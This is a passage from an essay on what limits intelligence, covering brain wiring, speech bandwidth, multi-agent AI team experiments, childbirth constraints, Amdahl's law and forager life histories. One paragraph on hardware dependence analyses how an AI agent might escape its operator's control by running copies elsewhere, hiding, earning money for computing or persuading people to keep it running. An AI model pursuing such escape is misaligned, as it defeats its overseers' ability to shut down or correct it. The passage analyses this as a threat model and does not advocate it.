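Neurons that exchange many signals can sit close together, which keeps most connections short. Species with larger brains have more distinct brain regions, and their left and right hemispheres take on different functions. Changizi told Scientific American that this specialisation, which biologists long regarded as a sign of intelligence, may only compensate for larger brains having relatively fewer connections. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not noticeably cleverer, and it could not connect them as thoroughly as a mouse does.

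Brain scans support part of this account. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, compared 14 primate species whose brains differ in size up to 350-fold. Larger brains had sparser long-distance connections and tighter local clusters, and the wiring of their left and right hemispheres differed more. But the researchers had only one brain from each of seven species, and they inferred the connections from the movement of water in the tissue instead of tracing individual axons.

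A brain that limits its long connections may lose some ability. One study of 29 people found that those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once. The sample was small and the finding is a correlation, but it fits the conclusion of *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

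Because of these constraints, each additional neuron is less useful and requires more resources. That is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from brain size, but it does not imply a sharp limit just above the human level. White matter makes up about 11% of a mouse's brain and 27% of a macaque's, but Ardesch and colleagues cite nearly the same figure, 40–41%, for chimpanzees and people, even though human brains are several times larger. In *Scientific American*'s "The Limits of Intelligence", the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate the limit on thin axons, says he doubts there is a hard limit on brain function and thinks that devoting more resources to it just becomes less and less worthwhile.

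### The information rate of speech

People can also combine their abilities without enlarging any brain, but information passes between them at a far lower rate than it does within a brain. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same short texts aloud in 17 languages. Speakers of some languages produced about twice as many syllables per second as speakers of others, but each of their syllables carried less information. The average rate was about 39 bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

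This figure probably overstates how much a listener learns. The researchers measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it, but a listener who follows the topic can predict much more. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) account for this and estimate about 13 bits per second for English, assuming 160 words a minute, five letters a word and one bit a letter.

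Roughly 200 million axons connect the two hemispheres of a human brain. If each carried one bit per second, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, the hemispheres would exchange information about five million times as fast as two people talking.

A person who thinks twice as well as everyone else cannot talk twice as fast, and the listeners could not keep up anyway. This limits how much a group gains from its cleverest member, especially when the others need to learn the reasoning behind a conclusion. But an instruction such as "boil the water first" takes a second to say and can save lives even among people who know nothing about bacteria.

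### Can a leader be too clever?

Some psychologists argue that a large gap in intelligence makes communication harder still. Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied gifted children, claimed in *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942) that a leader has to be more intelligent than the group, but not too much more. If the gap exceeded about 30 IQ points, she thought, leadership would not form or would break down. Thirty points is two standard deviations on modern IQ tests, where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. The book follows twelve children with extraordinarily high scores and vividly describes the isolation of some of them, but a sample this small, chosen for high scores, cannot establish the gap at which influence begins to fall.

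*Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups* (Simonton, 1985) turned the idea into mathematical models. A more intelligent speaker can out-argue more of the group, but fewer of its members can follow the argument. If comprehension falls quickly enough as the speaker's intelligence rises, influence peaks when the speaker is moderately more intelligent than the group. In one version, the peak is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, or an IQ of 118 in an average group. Because the model assumes this fall in comprehension, its results are not evidence that the fall occurs.

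Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested the prediction in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in private companies and asked about eight colleagues of each manager to rate that manager's leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, close to the model's predicted peak, and then declined. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for personality, age, sex, company and country.

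This is the best evidence for the claim, but it has several weaknesses. The ratings measured what colleagues thought of a manager's style, which may differ from what the manager's team achieved. The researchers tested the managers but not the people who rated them, so they did not observe the gap in intelligence that the theory is about. Only a minority of the managers scored above 120, so the declining part of the curve is less certain than the rising part. Across studies more broadly, more intelligent people are somewhat more likely to lead and to lead well. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections, although such a correlation would not reveal a decline at the highest levels of intelligence.

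Even if the decline is real, it affects only influence through explanation. Patients can benefit from a vaccine without understanding how its inventor designed it. Officials sought von Neumann's advice even though he was far cleverer than they were. A gap in ability could limit an AI system that had to persuade people with arguments they could not follow, but such a system might also be better at explaining things simply. Copies of the same model would have no such gap between them.

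### Did language displace memory?

Language may have had a different kind of drawback. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) showed chimpanzees several numerals on a screen, covered them with white squares and rewarded the animals for touching the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to scan the screen, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right, compared with about 40% for university students.

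Matsuzawa later proposed that the common ancestor of chimpanzees and people had this kind of memory and that the human lineage lost it as language took over the brain tissue that had supported it. If so, a brain of limited size could gain one ability only by giving up another, and general intelligence would be harder to increase than any single skill.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because Ayumu had practised the task extensively and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice*, trained two people, and both came to match Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) reached a similar result in *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* These samples are tiny, but a few people are enough to show that human brains can still do the task.

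Ayumu was also unusual among chimpanzees. His mother, Ai, had worked with numerals for much longer, yet her accuracy fell as the display time got shorter, as the students' did. Even if chimpanzees do have better memory of this kind, their ancestors might have evolved it after the two lineages separated, in which case humans never had it. It remains possible that humans lost some memory as they gained language, but there is little reason to count this among the known costs of language. The benefits are clearer. Language lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, which may have favoured larger brains.

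### Copying what a model has learned

People pass on skills slowly because they cannot transfer the connections between their neurons. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. Hinton (2022), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. An AI model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, which can be copied exactly and run on any suitable computer.

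A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer the whole model in under two minutes, while speech, at 39 bits per second, would take about 900 years. This comparison overstates the difference, because much of the file is redundant and a speaker can rely on what the listener already knows. But copying the file reproduces all of the model's skills exactly, which no teacher can do for a student in any amount of time.

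What one agent learns does not automatically reach other copies of the same model. An agent that discovers something during a task usually records it as text and leaves its parameters unchanged. Other copies can read the text, but each must use computing power to read it and may misunderstand it. To put the discovery into the parameters, developers have to train the model further and distribute the new version. They also cannot simply add together the changes from two copies that trained separately for a long time, because the changes may conflict.

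Developers avoid this problem in ordinary training by constantly synchronising the copies. Thousands of chips each process different examples, calculate how the parameters should change, then all apply the average of those changes. In effect, every copy learns from every other copy's examples at each step, and nothing similar is possible among people. Synchronisation does, however, require the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data.

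Computers also have a wiring problem, because moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy. Engineers reduce this overhead by using each fetched number many times, for example by answering many users' requests together, but chips still often sit idle waiting for data.

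Adding processors increases the traffic between them. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that, in a simulation of the human brain on graphics processors, total communication time rose with the number of processors. The simulation ran more efficiently when the researchers divided up the neurons to balance computation against communication. Large brains appear to have evolved to limit communication in a similar way, by keeping most connections local.

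Communication delay constrains software much less than it constrains brains. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons, so a model can run on chips spread across a building. But chips also work much faster than neurons, so shorter delays matter, and a signal in fibre covers only 20 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that, for three-month training runs, data transfer would begin to leave many chips idle above about 10²⁸ operations and would make runs above about 10³¹ infeasible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The calculation assumes roughly the hardware and training methods of 2024, and improvements in either would raise both limits.

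### When more agents help

Copies of a model can also work as a team, which requires coordination. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* warns against assuming that groups of AI agents will show collective intelligence because human groups do. Controlled experiments are a better guide to how AI agents work together than this comparison with humans.

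The most extensive is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately, in others they debated or answered to a coordinator, and one kind combined a coordinator with direct discussion. The researchers gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. Averaged over the models, the results varied enormously by task:

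| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. The planning tasks, however, require steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, then used its budget on messages about these subtasks.

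Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns of reasoning than single agents. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7 power of the number of agents, so doubling a team's size more than tripled the number of turns. With a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team had less capacity left for the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent that already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. One reason is that an agent that succeeds 80% of the time leaves little to improve. Better models should therefore benefit less from teamwork on the same tasks, though people will also give them harder ones. The threshold is only a rough guide. Office work is above it in the table but still gained slightly, and the effect behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all 260 set-ups coming from six sets of tasks.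 Most of the teams were also small, though a side experiment used up to nine agents.

Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the study measures the value of dividing a fixed amount of computing among agents. An operator who adds agents and pays for more computing may still get more done, though less per dollar.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) based the title of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* on Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a software engineering book that argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. They assigned between 1 and 32 agents to eight web-development tasks and let the total number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, grow with team size. Tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout.

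This result identifies the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent. The experiment did not measure whether larger teams produced better software, and a team whose extra members did almost nothing would also have used few tokens per agent. The result does illustrate how quickly coordination can grow, since eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk and 32 agents form 496. If all communication goes through one coordinator, 32 agents need only 31 links. When Wu and colleagues tried a team organised around a coordinator, it produced work about as good as that of existing systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

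### Crowding and scarcity

Agents that work separately can also interfere with one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. Each agent used a small language model to predict demand from recent rounds. The more sophisticated groups contained several different models, and their agents adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses. In one version, the agents also formed factions.

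When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than the simplest group did, but they almost never overloaded it when it could serve well over half. When it had room for only one agent, the group with factions overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, although the agents that benefited most still won 84.2% of the time.

The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. In the simplest group, each agent decided at random whether to use the resource, with a probability that Johnson had set to match the capacity. With room for one of seven agents, each tried to use the resource with probability 1/7, which overloads it in about 26% of rounds. The other agents did not know the capacity, so some of the difference between groups reflects Johnson's knowledge rather than the agents' intelligence. Some of the success under abundance also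 came from underuse. In the group with factions, only three or four agents typically used the resource even when there was room for more. Johnson cites a separate study in which larger commercial models did worse in the same kind of game, which is more direct evidence that greater capability can hurt a group.

Agents can crowd together even when their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server had broken down and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents had a final chance to finish their jobs. The recovered server could complete six jobs and the other server two.

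The researchers told the agents how a server could recover and showed all nine a record of a successful request. Every agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose the recovered server. That server completed six jobs while the other stood idle, so the group finished two fewer jobs than it could have. Any one agent would have done better by switching, since it had a two-in-three chance of success at the crowded server and was certain to succeed at the empty one.

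Sharing the record still reduced this model's missed deadlines from 29.7% to 18.8%, because without the shared record most of the agents ignored the recovered server. But copies of one model that receive the same information tend to make the same choice, a disadvantage of exact copying that human groups are less likely to face.

Giving agents different numbers may be a simple remedy. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers without explaining what the numbers were for. With two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared the same number. These agents could not send messages, but agents in practical use often can, and large numbers of them have already coordinated outside controlled experiments.

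## Birth, growth and action in the physical world

A large brain also makes birth harder. A baby's head nearly fills the opening of its mother's pelvis, and labour can stall if the fit is too tight. Obstructed labour has been a major cause of death among mothers and babies throughout history. It affects about 16% of deliveries, according to *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025).

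In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this problem the "obstetrical dilemma". Human ancestors walked upright long before their brains grew, and walking had favoured a compact pelvis. When larger brains evolved, the birth canal was too small for a baby whose brain was as mature as a newborn ape's. Washburn proposed that mothers came to give birth earlier in the baby's development, so more of the brain's growth happened after birth.

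For the dilemma to explain why human brains stopped growing, something must have kept the pelvis from widening, and the size of a newborn's head must have limited the size of an adult's brain. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### What a wider pelvis would cost

When a walker stands on one leg, the body's weight pulls the unsupported side of the pelvis down, and muscles on the outside of the standing leg's hip hold the pelvis level. Hip joints set further apart give the weight a longer lever, so these muscles should have to work harder and burn more energy.

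Wider hips appear to add little to the energy used in walking. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, built computer models of ten adults from recordings of their walking, then moved the hip joints 20% and 40% further apart or closer together. In the wider models the outer hip muscles worked harder, but other muscles worked less, and the total stayed within the normal range of differences between people. That is a lenient test, because selection can act on a consistent disadvantage much smaller than the differences between individuals. But Gildee and Kramer also cite another simulation, in which a 20% change in width altered the energy used in walking by about 1%. For a forager who used 400 kilocalories a day on walking, that is 4 kilocalories, far less than the roughly 30 extra that a 10% larger brain would use.

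*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) calculates how much wider the pelvis would have to be for human babies to be born at the same stage of brain growth as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are born with brains about 40% of adult size, and humans with brains less than 30%. At 40%, a human newborn would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres and a head less than 3 centimetres wider than newborns have today. Some women already have a pelvis that much wider than average. The calculation overestimates the extra width needed for most babies, since 640 is 40% of 1,600 cubic centimetres and most adult brains are smaller than that.

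Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, object that Washburn was concerned with how walking had shortened the hipbone, not with the width of the pelvis. Evidence about width therefore counts against the version of his argument in most later work, but not against the original.

A wider birth canal may harm the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle across the bottom of the pelvis. In an upright animal, this muscle has to support the organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus. Xu and colleagues measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 British adults and compared the results with their genes and medical records. Women with wider birth canals were more likely to suffer prolapse, in which organs sink through the pelvic floor. Genes for narrower canals were associated with more emergency caesareans and more labour obstructed by the mother's pelvis, but not with labour obstructed by the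 baby's position, which the width of the pelvis should not affect. People with wider canals also reported walking more slowly. All the associations were modest. The participants were aged 40 to 80, but prolapse after a first birth could make a second child less likely and so affect selection.

Fossils fit this account. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the pelvis of a young Neanderthal woman and compares it with those of two other adult Neanderthals and 112 living people. The parts that matter for childbirth were much alike in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differed. If walking had set the size of the birth canal, both sets of parts should have changed together. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the main conflict was between childbirth and the pelvic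 floor, although three adult Neanderthals are a small sample to generalise from.

Newborns' heads also fit tightly through the mother's pelvis in some primates that don't walk upright. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborns' heads with their mothers' pelvic openings across primates. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but bushbabies, squirrel monkeys and patas monkeys have tighter ones. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. Selection can evidently favour large newborn heads even when many births fail, so the pelvis does not impose a fixed maximum on head size.

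The pelvis can also evolve along with the head. Xu and colleagues found that pelvic proportions are highly heritable and that some of the genes associated with a wider head are also associated with a wider birth canal (a genetic correlation of 0.22). A mother who passes on genes for a large head is therefore somewhat more likely to have room for it.

### What sets the date of birth

Washburn's idea that human babies are born early looks doubtful. Dunsworth and colleagues found that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's size. A human newborn's brain is 47% larger than a newborn gorilla's. The human newborn's brain is a small fraction of its adult size mainly because the adult brain is so large.

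Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that the mother's metabolism determines when she gives birth. People can sustain only a limited rate of energy use for months at a time, which the researchers estimated at about 2.1 times the rate at complete rest. A fetus needs more energy each week, and on this account labour begins when it needs more than its mother can supply.

Twins and triplets provide some support. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* reports that pregnancies are shorter and each baby weighs less when a mother carries more babies, and that underweight mothers are more likely to give birth early. Several babies together need more energy than one, but they also stretch the womb more, which could bring on labour by itself.

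The proposed limit on a pregnant woman's energy use, 2.1 times her resting rate, came from a study of only 12 women. Cordey and colleagues combined 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries. Average energy use exceeded the proposed limit in four of the studies, and across all of them it kept rising through pregnancy instead of levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to push its mother past the limit, while most newborns weigh about 3.5 kilograms. The studies used different methods and measured women at different weeks, so they cannot establish the true limit. Still, a limit of 2.1 looks too low to explain when most women give birth.

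The evidence does not clearly favor either account. Xu and colleagues found no link between the shape of a woman's pelvis and the length of her pregnancies. One might expect a link if the pelvis determined the timing of birth, but differences among women today are weak evidence of what happened over a million years. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* proposes that metabolism and the pelvis are connected and vary together from woman to woman.

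### Growing a brain after birth

A newborn's brain has a volume of about 350 to 400 cubic centimetres and has to grow by roughly 900 more. The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for the baby's brain to be as mature at birth as a chimpanzee's. Instead, the human brain keeps growing after birth the way a fetus's brain does. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, this pattern evolved millions of years after upright walking.

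Because most brain growth happens after birth, the birth canal limits adult brain size only indirectly. A lineage could have evolved larger adult brains without larger newborn heads if the brain grew faster or for longer in childhood. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest extending this growth as a possible human enhancement. Evolution might not have done so, they explain, because a slower childhood was far riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now. They also cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, which means that brain size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ability (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Even if head size had been strictly limited, selection could still have acted on many other differences that affect ability.

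The brain's energy use peaks in early childhood, when it has the most connections between neurons. A five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). Kuzawa and colleagues put the peak at 43% of all the energy a child uses in a day. They found that from infancy to puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain uses more glucose. They infer that children grow slowly to free energy for the brain.

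The matching curves do not establish this, because many things change as a child gets older. Growing slowly also saves little energy directly. A four-year-old gains about 2 kilograms a year, and if each gram of new tissue takes 5 kilocalories to make, the growth uses only 27 kilocalories a day. Growing twice as fast would take another 27, about 2% of the child's food. Most of the energy saving must come from having a smaller body to maintain for several years, which also means less work for the parents who feed the child.

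### Heat and head injuries

A brain turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, and people become confused and then collapse if the brain gets a few degrees too hot. Blood carries most of the heat away. About three-quarters of a litre flows through an adult's brain each minute, enough to remove 15 watts while warming by only about 0.3°C. If a larger brain received proportionally more blood, the blood would warm no more than before, so the brain's own heat does not seem to set a firm limit on its size.

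The danger of overheating is greater during exercise on a hot day, when muscles produce hundreds of watts of heat and the blood reaches the brain already warm. Falk (1990), in *Brain evolution in Homo*, proposed that upright walking changed the veins of the skull in a way that helped cool the brain, removing an earlier limit on its size. The evidence is indirect because fossils preserve only the holes that some of those veins passed through.

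Larger brains are also easier to injure. When a blow makes the head turn suddenly, the brain lags behind the skull and its tissue stretches. *Scaling of experimental data on cerebral concussion in sub-human primates to concussion threshold for man* (Ommaya et al., 1967) used a rule that the rotational acceleration a brain can withstand falls as the two-thirds power of its mass, if shape and material stay the same. A brain 10% heavier could withstand about 6% less acceleration, and one twice as heavy about 37% less. How much this mattered to survival depends on how often human ancestors hit their heads, which is hard to know.

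### Software still needs hardware

An AI model does not have to pass through a birth canal or grow up. If it is too large for one chip, its developers split it across several. Two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a model with 70 billion parameters. Heat does constrain chips, and in the mid-2000s it largely stopped manufacturers from raising processor speeds, so they put more processors on each chip instead. They could redesign the whole chip within a few years, whereas evolution has to modify a working brain in small steps.

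Every model depends on physical equipment that people build and repair. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of a training run on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or nearly eight times a day, and Meta traced about 78% of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and engineers intervened substantially only three times, but software could not make a replacement chip or restore a failed power supply.

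The owner of a data centre can also cut the power, but this stops an agent only if no copy is running elsewhere. Unlike a person whose brain has shut down, a program can restart from a stored copy. An agent trying to escape its operator's control would need other computers, and someone would have to keep those supplied with electricity and spare parts. Greater intelligence does not remove this dependence, though it could help an agent hide, earn money for computing or persuade people to keep it running.

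An agent without a body can still do a great deal in the physical world by using a network to place orders, operate machines and pay people to do things. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The system looked up how to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot and produced the intended compounds. People moved the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

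### How far robots can replace human hands

Robots could do more of this work, but most of them are specialised. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024 and 542,000 installed that year (*World Robotics 2025*). Most repeat a narrow set of movements in a factory arranged around them. General-purpose robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Shipments had risen several-fold in a year, so the number in use by late 2026 is probably much larger, but still tiny compared with the world's billions of human workers. Many of the early machines went to researchers and exhibitions rather than ordinary jobs.

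Robots' abilities have improved quickly, though not as quickly as those of software. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* that a two-armed wheeled robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. Earlier robots had usually needed practice in the place where they would work. This robot still made mistakes, such as failing to open unfamiliar drawers. Later that year, research teams competed to control a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks. The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, reported in *Task adaptation of vision-language-action model* that they scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Simulation is an imperfect measure of real robots, but the result suggests that long sequences of ordinary physical work were still difficult at the end of 2025.

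Better models will probably make robots more capable, since the kinds of training that improved language models have also helped robots. But physical experience accumulates slowly, because a robot needs an hour to gather an hour of practice. A thousand robots can gather a thousand hours in the same time and share what they learn, but someone has to build them first.

### How slow steps limit a fast thinker

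Even an agent with good robots would have to wait for physical processes. Suppose that a fraction p of a project's time goes on thinking, and that thinking becomes s times faster. The thinking now takes p/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot run in parallel limit the gain from adding processors. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the same limit applies to a project in which only the thinking gets faster. If thinking takes half of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the project becomes only 1.98 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. Economists study similar bottlenecks across whole industries.

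The limit is much looser for software than for laboratory work. A programming project might take a person 100 days, with 95 spent reading, planning and writing code and 5 waiting for tests to run. An agent that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in 5.95 days, almost 17 times as fast.

Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of 16 substances kills a certain bacterium. The laboratory has one incubator, and each test takes five days. Testing the substances one at a time may take up to 15 tests, or 75 days, because if the first 15 fail, the last must be the right one. With 25 days of thinking, the project also takes 100 days. An agent that thinks 100 times faster still needs 75.25 days.

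A more intelligent agent could choose better tests. If the substances do not interfere with one another, it can mix eight of them and test the mixture. The result shows which group of eight contains the right one, and the agent can then test half of that group in the same way, and so on. Four tests, which take 20 days, are always enough. If the agent can first rule out 12 of the 16 substances with a computer simulation, it needs only two tests.

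| Project | Thinking by a person (days) | Waiting (days) | Total when thinking is 100 times faster (days) | Speed-up over the original 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 95 | 5 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| Laboratory, one substance at a time | 25 | 75 | 75.25 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory, halving the group | 25 | 20 | 20.25 | 4.9 |
| Laboratory, simulation and then halving | 25 | 10 | 10.25 | 9.8 |

Amdahl's law limits the value of speed more strictly than the value of intelligence, because it treats the slow part of the project as fixed, and a good choice of experiments can shorten that part. For the agent that tests one substance at a time, thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than six hours, far less than choosing better experiments would save.

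Intelligence can reduce the time spent on experiments only up to a point. Four yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, so no agent can guarantee finding the right substance among 16 with fewer than four tests unless it already has evidence against some of them. A simulation can supply that evidence only if it is accurate, and researchers usually need earlier experiments to make it so. If it wrongly rules out the right substance, the agent has to start again. Some processes also take a fixed time. Bacteria need hours or days to grow, and a trial that measures whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes at least five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts who will die.

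More equipment can also save time. With 15 incubators, the chemist could test 15 substances at once and have the answer in five days, sooner than with the cleverest sequence of tests in a single incubator.

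## Raising children and copying software

People need years of learning to make full use of a large brain, and while they learn, other people have to feed them. Hunter-gatherers eat more than they produce until they are nearly twenty. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, therefore treat the brain as an investment. It takes energy from birth onward, but most of the return comes in middle age, so a person who dies young never produces enough to make up for the energy used.

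Food and care that parents give to one child are not available for another. If a child's brain took longer to grow and train, it would have had to raise the child's production as an adult enough to make up for the siblings the parents could no longer feed. A more intelligent child could therefore be more successful in every way and still leave its parents with fewer descendants. The guppies with larger brains also had fewer offspring.

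### How long children run at a loss

A person's net production is the food they obtain minus the food they eat. Among the foragers in Kaplan and Robson's data, it falls until about age 14, reaches zero at 18 to 20, and peaks at about 45. Chimpanzees depend on their mothers' milk until about age 5 and then obtain about as much food as they eat.

| | Chimpanzees | Foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to age 15 | 35% | 60% |
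| Further years of life expected at 15 | 15 | 38 |
| Share of lifetime food eaten by 15 | 43% | 22% |
| Share of lifetime food produced by 15 | 40% | 4% |
| Largest average surplus per day | 250 kcal (females) | 1,750 kcal |
| Time between births if the first child survives | 67 months | 41 months |

The birth intervals come from *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000), which found that no forager children produced as much as they ate before their mid to late teens.

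Foragers take so long to support themselves because their food is hard to get. Chimpanzees get about 95% of their calories from food they can just pick, such as fruit and leaves, while foragers get only 8% that way. Foragers get another 32% from food they have to dig up, crack open or detoxify, and 60% from hunting. A hunter's return per hour quadruples between the ages of 20 and 35. Men are already nearly at their strongest by 20, so most of that gain probably comes from skill. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, women keep getting better at gathering roots until they are 35 to 45.

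These figures are weakened by limited data. Kaplan and colleagues had data on food production by age from only three societies, and they used chimpanzees' body size to estimate what they eat. Newer studies also suggest that forager children produce more than the table implies. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, cites researchers who followed Hadza children in Tanzania on foraging trips and counted what they ate along the way as well as what they brought back to camp. The children often obtained more calories in a day than an adult needs.

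Hagen simulated forager populations under 972 combinations of assumptions about how quickly people learn and how much adults produce. On average across these combinations, dependent children produced 60% of the energy they used. This figure is simulated, not measured, but it suggests that the 4% in the table is too low. Adults would still have to supply the other 40% of each child's energy for up to twenty years.

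The simulations also show that having more children could leave a family short of food. If a woman gave birth every four years until she was 38, she had 4.5 children on average, and over her adult life the family produced 148 kilocalories a day more than it ate. If she gave birth every three years, she had 6.1 children and the family fell short by 40 kilocalories a day. If she continued at that rate until she was 60, she had 10.3 children and the family fell short by 503 kilocalories a day. Parents could not make up such a shortfall later in life, because they would still have young children when they were old.

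Even families with fewer children usually needed food from others at some stage. *Reproduction and production in a social context* uses data from ten forager societies in which men produced 68% of all calories and 97% of the surplus beyond what the producers themselves ate. It also reports that families among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage, eat more than they produce until the parents are about 40 on average, then produce a surplus until the parents are in their late seventies. Tsimane women have nine births on average, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, so young parents may have several small children to feed at once.

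The timing of surpluses and deficits differs between societies. Among the Ache of Paraguay, young families seem to produce a surplus while parents in their forties and fifties run a deficit (*Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*). In all of these societies, food moves from people who have more than they need to people who have less.

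This help explains why forager women give birth more often than chimpanzees do, even though their children depend on others for far longer. Human intelligence made each child take more food and care to raise, but it also helped adults produce enough food to have children at least as often as other apes. A further increase in intelligence would have had to raise food production again to support children who needed even more.

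### Why the return depends on a long life

A skill that takes twenty years to learn is worth little to an animal that will probably be dead by thirty. Based on the table, a newborn forager can expect about 23 years of life after the age of 15 (0.60 × 38), and a newborn chimpanzee about 5 (0.35 × 15). If the same improvement to the brain brought each species one extra unit of food in each of those years, it would yield about 23 units per forager birth and 5 per chimpanzee birth.

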